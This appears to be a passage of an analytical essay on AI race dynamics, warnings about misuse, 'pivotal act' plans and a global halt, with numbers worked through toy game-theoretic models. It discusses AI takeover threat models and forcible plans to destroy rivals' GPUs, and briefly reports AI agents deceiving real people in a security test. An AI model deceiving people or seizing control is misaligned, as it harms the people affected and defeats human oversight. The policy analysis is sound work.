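That comparison overstates the value of racing, because nobody can be sure of winning. If both sides hurry and each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.18 when the rival's success is worth 0.2, and 0.27 when the rival's success is worth 0.8. Giving way is better when the rival's success is worth more than about 0.43.

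But giving way helps only if the rival then slows down. If the rival keeps hurrying, perhaps because a third competitor is close behind, its chance of alignment stays at 30%, and racing is better for anyone who prefers their own side even slightly. Company leaders often give this reason for not slowing down alone. Bourgon recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would like to go more slowly but that his competitors would race ahead. He accepted that one company's restraint wouldn't help much, because a less cautious company would take the lead.

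Pessimism about alignment lowers the value of winning, but it doesn't make giving way the better choice. If the proportions stay the same, so that a careful builder succeeds 2% of the time and a hurried one 1.2%, racing and winning is worth 0.012 and giving way to an unhurried rival is worth 0.004. Racing is still three times as good, because pessimism reduces both values by the same factor.

A lower chance of alignment makes it more attractive to try to stop everyone. Suppose that a global halt would eventually lead to a future worth 0.5, and that a side which tries for a halt and fails loses the race to an unhurried rival. If the chance of alignment is 50%, trying for a halt is better than racing only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. If the chance of alignment is 2%, trying for a halt is better if it has more than about a 1.6% chance of success. So pessimists can agree with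 Trump that losing the race is worse than winning it and still prefer trying for a halt to racing. Whether anyone could bring about a halt is a separate question.

### How a lead buys safety

The example above took the added risk from hurrying as given. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first published in 2013, models how teams would decide how much care to take. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability *minus* safety builds the AI first. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The example valued a rival's success at 0.2, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8.

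Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader's is greater by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is worth more when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

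| Leader's advantage | Safety if a rival's success is worth 0.2 | Safety if a rival's success is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 37.5% | 100% |

This supports part of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei say, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But halving the enmity between the teams allows the same increase in safety as doubling the lead, and when the teams are level, they abandon safety altogether.

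Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Their most surprising result is that the risk also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, partly because teams that know they are evenly matched cut their precautions to the minimum.

Companies now publish test results for almost every new model, so they know roughly how they compare with their rivals. The Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%, according to Stanford University researchers quoted by MyJoyOnline. Test scores don't directly measure how far ahead a company is, and American companies also have more computing power. But a gap this narrow doesn't look like the lead that Amodei wants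 to use for safety work.

Pessimists would object that the model treats full precautions as a guarantee against disaster. They think no precautions a company could take today would come close. Soares compared AI companies to engineers building a nuclear power station who have two safety programmes, one to find out what is happening inside the reactor and one to measure whether it is already exploding. He respects the people doing this work and is glad they do it, but thinks it shows how far the field is from understanding what it builds.

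The disagreement is therefore partly about time. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, whereas MIRI's writers think that alignment may take generations and doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a correct solution. A two-year lead would provide 4% of the time needed if alignment takes fifty years, but two thirds if it takes three. If it takes three, the leader's willingness to use its lead for alignment work could decide whether humanity survives.

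### What builders could do differently

Even if no builder can align a superintelligence, some may be more likely than others to notice trouble and stop. Soares pointed out that the company behind the submersible that imploded on a dive to the *Titanic* had covered the hull with sensors to warn of failure. The US Coast Guard later found that the data had shown a warning sign in July 2022, about eleven months before the implosion, but the company kept diving. A careful AI company would have to act on such a warning while the evidence was still ambiguous and its competitors were close behind. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after worrying tests, but cancelling one release is much easier than giving up the race.

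MIRI's writers reply that a cautious project that halts does nothing to stop incautious ones from going ahead. This is true if nobody follows its example. But suppose one possible leader has a 30% chance of stopping when it sees a serious warning and another has a 5% chance. Suppose also that when the leader stops, the other builders follow half the time, and that the resulting halt leads to a future worth 0.5. The first leader is then better by 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06, which is nearly four times what winning was worth with a 2% chance of alignment. The first leader's advantage stays larger than that value as long as others would follow at least one time in eight.

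Pessimists therefore have a reason to care who is ahead, though a different one from Amodei's. They should want the leader to be someone who would stop and could persuade others to stop. A government can probably get others to stop more easily than a company can, because it can bind every company within its borders and negotiate with other governments.

It is hard to say which government would be more willing to slow down. Trump rejects a slowdown, and MyJoyOnline reports that he has called the risk to humans "a hoax". China's foreign ministry has called for cooperation and warned that "narratives of threat" get in the way of it, but such statements are easy to make, and a country that is slightly behind has more to gain from asking the leading country to slow down. Bourgon is fairly hopeful about Trump, who likes making deals and has changed his mind before.

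Aschenbrenner, who holds the race-to-win view, also hopes to reach a treaty, by getting far ahead and then offering terms. This could work if the country that is behind accepts that it has lost. But Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States came close to such a lead. A government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently probably would not wait for an offer, and might race harder or attack the rival's data centres.

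Karnofsky distinguished two frames in 2021. In the "competition" frame, the main question is who will have power when advanced AI arrives, so it makes sense to help a good country or company move faster. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that everybody rushes into something terrible, so it makes sense to slow down, cooperate and share safety research. He thinks both matter but expects people to favour competition for bad reasons. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared disaster that nobody intended, and speeding up a company's AI tends to be more lucrative than slowing everyone down.

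He also expects people to be too confident about who the good guys are. Allowing for this removes most of the advantage of racing in the earlier example, where racing was worth 0.3 and giving way was worth 0.1. Suppose someone is only 70% sure that their own side is the better builder, which leaves a 30% chance that the two sides' values, 1 and 0.2, should be swapped. An aligned superintelligence built by their own side is then worth 0.76 on average, and one built by the rival 0.44. Racing is worth 0.3 × 0.76, or about 0.23, and giving way to an unhurried rival is worth 0.5 × 0.44, or 0.22.

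## Does warning about misuse speed up the race?

Some pessimists fear that warnings about AI misuse will make governments hurry to get AI into hands they trust, even though the people giving the warnings usually want everyone to be more careful with it. The warnings would then raise the risk that pessimists consider far larger, that nobody will control superintelligence.

### How a warning could turn into a race

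Scholars of international relations use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified. A speaker names something that must survive, such as a country's independence, and a threat to it. Listeners who accept the claim will tolerate secrecy, spending and shortcuts that they would otherwise question.

Warnings about AI misuse might speed up the race. If an expert warns that a dictator with superintelligence could rule the world, officials may conclude that their own country must have it first. They might then pay companies to work with the army, keep research secret and stop scientists from sharing results with the rival country. If the rival's officials notice and do the same, both governments will have less time for safety work and less reason to believe each other's promises.

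A simple game in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) helps show where a warning might do harm. Two countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, so they mainly need to trust each other. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

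If a warning convinces the government that living under its rival's superintelligence would be worth −20 instead of 0, it needs to be more than 72% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A warning about loss of control has the opposite effect. If everyone dies whenever anyone races, and that also counts as −20, the government does better by holding back even if it barely trusts its rival.

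The −20 is invented, and a milder warning about loss of control might not work. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. Fear of extinction would stop such a government only if it thought losing control was more likely than China building superintelligence.

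Pessimists therefore do want governments to securitize AI, but by treating superintelligence itself as the threat, whoever builds it. The political scientist Nathan Sears called securitizing a threat to all of humanity "macrosecuritization," and studied why great powers so often fail at it. He argued that no nation can survive if humanity doesn't. Katzke and Futerman agree, but point out that a government may still think a rival is more likely than superintelligence to destroy its nation.

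### Which warnings point towards racing?

"Misuse" covers several dangers, and racing looks like a solution to only some of them.

| Warning | Obvious response | Would building superintelligence first seem to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists could use AI to make a plague | Restrict dangerous models and improve defences against disease | Not much |
| A president or chief executive could stage a coup | Audit AI systems and divide control of them | No, because it could hand someone the means |
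| A hostile government could dominate the world | Deny it chips, make a treaty with it or beat it | Yes |
| Nobody could control the AI | Stop building it, or build it more carefully than others would | Only to someone who trusts their own precautions |

Only a warning about a hostile government leads directly to a race. Fear of terrorists could even slow development, since faster progress would give them better tools. The pessimists' objection is therefore too broad when they apply it to all talk of misuse.

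A person who starts with the fear of extinction can also end up racing, as in the last row. Both routes depend on the belief that somebody will build superintelligence anyway.

### The case against talking about a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of telling people there is one. They worried that either could encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage researchers and countries to cooperate.

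Katzke and Futerman make a different argument, starting from a premise held by supporters of a race. If superintelligence would let the first country to build it defeat every other army, and governments know this, a rival with nuclear weapons would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or ordinary bombs. Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, because a project that size would use a great deal of electricity and employ many researchers. If spies could steal the work, the leading country would lose its advantage, and if they couldn't, rivals would be more tempted to attack.

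The same assumption makes loss of control worse. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. To get so far ahead of everyone else's AI, it would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if its owners controlled it, they could use it against their own country's courts and voters.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up fighting the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the model, if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but high hostility can remove that restraint. Warnings matter here because they may change how hostile people feel long before anyone has a superintelligence.

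These are good reasons to fear a race if governments hold certain beliefs, but they don't show whether warnings about misuse lead governments to hold those beliefs.

### Who told Washington about the race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the US story of an AI race with China back to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. US companies soon found the story useful. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

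The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies that had warned about China, such as Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts. In 2024 a website aimed at Californians and funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried the claim that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

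This fits the pessimists' account, with the large difference that many of these people weren't warning about misuse. They were saying that China would get richer or better armed, and they wanted contracts or less regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that combining economic and security aims helps US companies win government support. These people could have made most of the same arguments even if nobody had ever worried about a dictator with superintelligence.

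The story has also supported opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and its officials later feared that whoever reached AGI first would keep a permanent advantage. The Trump administration talks even more about winning, but some of its advisers doubt that AGI is close and say America wins if the world runs on American technology. It has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this as a sign that the US government doesn't consistently act as if it were racing.

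### Has China joined in?

Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear to be trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, but may feel forced to if the story takes hold. Transformer's account supports the first part. China's main AI plan is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power for such a project.

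An incident from 2025 suggests how American rhetoric might affect Chinese politics. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the United States published its plan for "global dominance". A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The pessimists' account predicts this effect, but one person's remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

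But talk of a race hasn't prevented all cooperation. Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, while still rejecting any slowdown. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that they agreed to hold the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its statement, China called the talks simply an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The agreement doesn't limit anyone's research, but it is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that governments who think they are racing can't cooperate.

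### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that warnings about misuse cause racing is weak. People used the threat of China to ask for things and often got them, but we don't know what the government would have done otherwise. China did announce large ambitions, AI did become more useful to armies, and companies would have lobbied for money with whatever argument worked.

The sources also overlap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and the study behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him when they say that Americans largely invented the story of China racing to superintelligence. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays, published at Cambridge University, where Ó hÉigeartaigh works, which warns that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling. They may well all be right, but their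 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several separate groups would be.

Better evidence would come from an experiment in which officials each read one of three warnings, about terrorists, a foreign dictator or loss of control, and then say how fast their country should develop AI. Even that would measure opinions rather than budgets. For now, it is plausible that talk about hostile governments encourages racing, but much less plausible that talk about misuse in general does.

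### The complaint about Amodei

Amodei's critics think his writing is a clear case of the problem. In an online discussion in 2026, a longtime MIRI employee said Amodei had called for racing against China earlier and more loudly than any other head of an AI company, and had been the loudest in dismissing the chance of an agreement with it. Amodei has said that the belief that doom is inevitable is self-fulfilling. The employee replied that the belief that the US and China can't cooperate is a much better example.

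The passage most likely to worry other countries is in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes a group of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped opposing democracy. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think this plan gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security, and perhaps to risk a war. That is a reasonable guess about how those governments would read the essay, but it isn't evidence that they read it that way.

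His reasons for this view are not foolish. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that AI is so valuable to economies and armies, and an agreement so hard to enforce, that he can't see how anyone could persuade China to stop. He compares selling China advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He still supports some international cooperation, and calls for a taboo on the worst uses of AI by governments, including democratic ones.

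In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about chips but doubts that Amodei's adversarial tone leads to good outcomes. A safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 40% thinks the tone encourages authoritarian countries to race harder. He believes the two sides could verify a deal to slow down, for example by each destroying a large part of its computing power, though he doesn't expect them to want one.

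The chip restrictions may also have backfired. Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have held it back. If they did spur it, China could end up closer behind, and Amodei would have less of the time he wants for safety.

The critics' best point is that Amodei warned that a dictatorship with powerful AI would be terrible and also concluded that stopping was untenable. Listeners who agree with him on both points have little choice but to race, whereas someone who accepts only the warning can conclude that nobody should build powerful AI. His more recent support for a slower pace only partly answers the complaint.

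### What else such warnings have done

Fear of misuse has often led to restraint. In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons programme, and in 1972 governments began signing a treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built a huge programme, so a treaty without inspections can fail badly. Still, the fear of germ warfare didn't drive the United States into a race.

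The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 to test AI systems, was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 because the government wanted to stress crime and national security. This looks like a small example of securitization. But in July 2026 AISI caught agents deceiving real people during a hacking exercise, so people who set out to study misuse found misbehaviour nobody had asked for.

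Warnings about misuse can also lead to easy fixes that have nothing to do with who wins the race. Mowshowitz mentions an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Requiring suppliers to check their orders would make it harder to start a plague and wouldn't lead anyone to build superintelligence sooner.

Warnings about extinction may have sped up the race too. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The MIRI employee who criticised Amodei calls this a myth that spreads because it is funny, and doubts that MIRI sped up AI on balance.

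Altman had a motive to tease a critic, so his word alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because the pace of progress alarmed them, according to Transformer, and then built one of the leading companies in the race. Anyone who blames warnings about misuse for how people reacted to them should judge warnings about extinction by the same standard.

Keeping quiet has drawbacks too. A government that hasn't heard how AI could help someone stage a coup won't audit its robot soldiers for secret loyalties. Silence from experts would also leave the subject to people with something to sell, as much of it already is. And if the public later learned that researchers had played down one danger to draw attention to another, it would have less reason to believe them about either.

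The MIRI employee mainly demands that Anthropic tell the public plainly how dangerous its technology is, without softening the message for effect. This is hard to reconcile with asking Anthropic to say less about dictators, but it fits more easily with asking Amodei to add, whenever he warns about China, that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence serve China or anyone else.

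## Do "pivotal act" plans themselves concentrate power?

The best-known alignment pessimists doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence, but for years they thought humanity's most likely route to safety was for a careful group to build a powerful AI and use it to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. That group would hold more power over other people than any government has ever had.

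### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls such a deed a pivotal act. In an article now on LessWrong, he defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He made the definition strict because he expected researchers to argue that whatever they were already working on would somehow help save the world.

He compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones disastrous. Changing the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but not pivotal.

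One of his examples involves no force. An AI builds machines that copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times as fast as a living brain. In one year, the copies could do a total of 500,000 years of work on alignment, while everyone else would have only that year to build something dangerous.

### Why one careful project is not enough

Most discussion of pivotal acts has been about stopping other projects by force. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that somebody would have to do this. Computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Even if the first group is careful, builds a safe AI and uses it only for harmless work, the other five could still do so. If each has an even chance of destroying the world, humanity has about a 3% chance of surviving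 all five.

He also argues that a weak AI could not stop others from building dangerous AI. If ordinary abilities were enough, people could do it today without AI. They can't, because their rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that could do it would have to come up with things its makers couldn't, and such an AI could also kill everyone. A sponge is perfectly safe, he notes, but owning one doesn't stop anybody else. He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts".

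His usual example of a strong enough act is to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. Microscopic machines would have to find chips all over a very complicated world, and he thinks it would be needlessly hard to align an AI to do that. He chose the example because it slightly overestimates the power required. He also thought every real candidate was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss, so he wanted one he could disown. He is candid about this, but readers still don't know which act he would favour.

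The example also shows that "act" is a misleading word, because burning the GPUs once would not be enough. Factories could make more, and angry governments would have strong reasons to order them. Whoever burned the chips would have to monitor the factories for as long as AI stayed dangerous and be able to hold off armies that tried to stop them.

Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take the term to mean a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI. He is right that the definition doesn't require a takeover, as the example of the fifty researchers shows. But acts that work by stopping everyone else look a lot like one.

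### Trouble before the act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objections in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed with the pessimists that AGI could cause extinction, and that if other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He had met at least a dozen people who had sincerely concluded that the first team with a safe AGI should therefore shut down all the others by force, for instance by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening to.

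Critch thought advocates of pivotal acts had looked only at what would happen after the act. He argued that a company would have to plan it for years, and that the planning itself would do damage. The company would need employees who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop trusting it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect any newcomer who doubted the plan. Once it had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use the AI quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

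If a company planned to destroy its rivals' computers, the rivals would probably hear of it from people who changed jobs. The rivals would then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to hurry. In the race model described earlier, the more rivals fear the leader's success, the less care the leader can take without losing the race.

Critch thought humanity should have some hardware-destroying weapons, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escaped or a reckless country built one. But he objected to AI companies planning to build them. He argued that long before AGI, a company will have surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

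This is the weakest part of his case. Governments have never jointly banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though everyone understands what a plague is and no large industry depends on the work. Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone but doesn't compare them with the chance that governments would fail to act at all. Someone who thinks that chance is close to 100% could accept every drawback and still prefer the company's plan. But they would have to account for how much the plan would make rivals rush, and I have seen no estimate of that.

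A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected to the concept itself, arguing that it nudges people towards heroic deeds and that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

### Who controls the drones?

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguished the result from the way of reaching it. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

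Critch thought a process would be safer than a pivotal act because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody would alarm everyone else by preparing to change the world alone. A chief executive also wouldn't need to employ people willing to break into other companies, who might one day steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer. He didn't predict that a process would succeed.

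Yudkowsky replied by asking how the world dictatorship that ran the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who stood in the way, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, since a vaguer plan sounds less scary only because its steps are hidden.

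Other readers raised practical objections. One pointed out that an emitter able to disable distant computers might amount to a missile, that it would sometimes fire at the wrong target, and that it might have to fire from the United States into China or Russia. Another argued that a system complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably also be complicated enough for the AI to hack.

Yudkowsky was right that Critch had left out the force. But dividing control of the drones can make abuse much less likely. Suppose a single group has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the system. If five governments share control, each with the same 10% chance, and any use needs the consent of three, the chance of abuse falls to about 0.9%. This assumes their motives are independent, which they might not be, since governments can share an interest in silencing critics. Sharing control would also slow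 the response in an emergency.

### Is the idea inconsistent?

Pessimists dismiss the threat of would-be dictators because they think nobody can control a superintelligence. But a pivotal act requires a small group to control a very powerful AI, so pessimists seem to think their friends could control an AI that a would-be dictator couldn't.

This charge fails logically, because someone can consistently believe that nobody will control an AI capable of a pivotal act and that, if humanity survives, it will probably be because somebody did. Yudkowsky uses the pivotal act to specify how much alignment would have to achieve, then argues that present methods won't achieve it. The charge also fails against the strategy MIRI (2017) published in a fundraising post, in which a careful project uses AI to end what MIRI called the acute risk period. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains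 that the post described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well, not MIRI's own plan.

Even if pessimists are right to give misuse little weight in their forecasts, they can't neglect it when designing a pivotal act. In the earlier example, the chance of misuse was only 1.7%, mainly because a superintelligence was so unlikely to obey anyone. But a pivotal act can work only if the AI obeys, and among the cases where it does, the chance of misuse is a third.

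Pessimists can answer that the AI would have only a limited task. MIRI wanted developers to do the most careful safety work they could manage and to give the AI only the abilities needed to end the period of danger. *Two clarifications* adds that a promising design wouldn't even search for solutions to problems its developers didn't want solved. These limits would help protect everyone from the AI, but not from the developers, who decide which problems they want solved. Yudkowsky himself argues that an AI able to drive red cars can drive blue ones too. By the same reasoning, an AI that can find and destroy every GPU could presumably find dissidents.

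They can also say that the group would give its power back. MIRI hoped that a stable period would follow the act, in which humanity could take its time deciding on its long-term future. It warned that anyone who rushed to impose their own idea of the best future was likely to make catastrophic mistakes. It said the project would need "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good, including the humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good to its members. MIRI said in 2017 that no existing project met all its conditions.

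These qualities are sensible, but they depend on the character of the people in charge. MIRI used "trustworthy command" to mean, in part, that the leaders understood the danger and that the technical leaders could delete the code without interference from anyone else. This independence protects the project from a reckless boss, but it also removes someone who could restrain the technical leaders.

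The stable period could be long, too. If alignment takes fifty years and the group has a 2% chance each year of starting to abuse its position, the chance that it does so within that time is 64%.

The bluntest answer is that a bad ruler is better than extinction. Yudkowsky would count any survivors at all as success, and this answer follows from that view. The next table tests it with invented values: 0 for extinction, 1 for a good future, and 0.1 for rule by a group that keeps its power. The other cells show what the plan is worth.

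| Chance that the AI obeys | A group with a 90% chance of giving power back | A group with a 10% chance of giving power back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0455 | 0.0095 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.095 |

Even the untrustworthy group is better than certain extinction, so the answer is right but incomplete. The plan is almost five times as valuable if the trustworthy group carries it out, whatever the chance of obedience. And if lasting rule by the untrustworthy group would be worse than extinction by more than a ninth of the value of a good future, its plan would do more harm than good.

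### Carlsmith on the urge to control

Carlsmith is uneasy about where the pessimists' outlook leads. If you can burn all the GPUs, even roughly, he asks, "what else can you do?" He places the pivotal act in a wider tradition of wanting somebody good to take charge. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that competition gradually destroys everything people value, and that the only escape is to put the whole universe under a gardener who cares about human values. He admitted that giving one authority that much control means you "risk Stalin". Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often seems willing to take the same risk.

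Carlsmith argues more sharply that this outlook offers little reason to distrust power as such. In a simple version of Yudkowsky's theory, nearly every sufficiently capable mind, humans included, would want to rule the universe and take all the resources. People call a misaligned AI bad for wanting this, but under the theory its only fault is that it has the wrong values. People then tend to approve of power when someone like themselves has it. Carlsmith thinks history has taught societies to be warier of power, which is why they developed individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances. He is part of a movement that wants power in order to do good, and he observes that sincerity can be frightening too.

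He thinks control is sometimes justified. In his view, governments should forbid people from making bioweapons in their basements and may regulate nuclear weapons, and if the same reasoning applies to AI, we should accept it. He also notes that Yudkowsky's scenario resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, one in which civilisation will be destroyed unless it gains much stronger powers to police people and settle conflicts between states.

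Carlsmith's criticism weakens the assumption that good intentions are an adequate safeguard, though it doesn't show that a pivotal act would be unnecessary. The pessimists' own belief that value is fragile adds to the concern, because if they are right, it matters a great deal which few people get to decide.

### Sabotage by states

Governments don't need an aligned AI to stop a project, because they already have hackers and missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on this. A country that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. This threat is supposed to deter everyone, much as the prospect of retaliation deters nuclear attacks.

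A pivotal act leaves one group in charge, while mutual sabotage is meant to prevent any country from getting that far ahead. But mutual sabotage leaves countries that can't threaten a superpower at the mercy of those that can.

It also wouldn't be enough for long, by Yudkowsky's reasoning. Sabotage works against large, visible data centres, but he expects the computing power needed for a deadly AI to keep falling until much weaker groups can afford it. Each attack might also start a war, as Katzke and Futerman feared. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, ten attacks would have about a 40% chance of starting at least one.

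### MIRI's change of mind

MIRI has moved away from hoping for a careful project. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said AGI might come sooner than MIRI had expected, which left less time for new companies to enter the field. MIRI therefore paid more attention to its relationships with existing companies, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which made sense if one of them might end up deciding everyone's future. By December 2017 MIRI thought AGI's builder could be anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration, so even then a pivotal act didn't have to mean rule by a private company.

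Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Bourgon explained that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI, because an international agreement would obviously be hard to enforce. MIRI changed its view because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had responded to warnings about extinction better than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

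MIRI's new aim was an agreement between the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to work, but everything else seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described a halt that would last "a very long time". In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without such a government effort.

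One MIRI staff member dissented in a note added to the January update, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research than through public campaigning. A reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

Bourgon gave practical reasons for the change, which didn't include the danger of giving a small group so much power. Still, the new aim gives misuse more weight than the old one did. MIRI wants the halt to last until people both understand the technology far better and can keep it away from "malicious or incautious actors".

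The questions Yudkowsky asked Critch now apply to Yudkowsky's own side. His article called for a strongly enforced agreement, so someone has to decide what to do about a country that refuses to sign, and who will do it. A group of governments is a better answer than a company, for the reasons Critch gave, but its members could still abuse its power.

Soares and Yudkowsky's proposal for what to do during a halt also raises concerns about power. They think humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and would prefer to make people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying minds into computers. A reader of MIRI's update replied that humans are fairly safe for one another today only because none of them is vastly more powerful than the rest, and that even the nicest person might wipe out everyone else by accident after millions of years of thinking at computer speed.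 Another reader suggested copying many people with different values and improving them slowly together, so that none got far ahead.

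## Would an enforced global halt remove every source of risk?

The pessimists' remedy, an enforced global halt, makes their ranking of the dangers less important in practice. If a government can make sure that nobody builds a superintelligence, it doesn't have to decide whether one that obeys nobody is more dangerous than one that obeys a dictator.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 1.7% chance of serving someone who misuses it. If the chance that somebody builds one is 90%, the overall risks are 85.5% and 1.5%. A halt that cut the chance of anyone building one to 20% would lower them to 19% and 0.3%. Both risks fall by the same proportion, regardless of which is larger.

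An enforced global halt would address only the dangers of superintelligence. People could still misuse weaker AI while it lasted, and whoever enforced it would have a good deal of power.

### An off switch, and a decision to use it

Barnett and Scher divide the remedy into an off switch and a halt. The off switch would let the world stop AI development whenever it chose to. If the world used it, companies and governments would stop developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers had good reason to think they could safely continue, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher separate the two because people who aren't worried about alignment may still agree that humanity should be *able* to stop.

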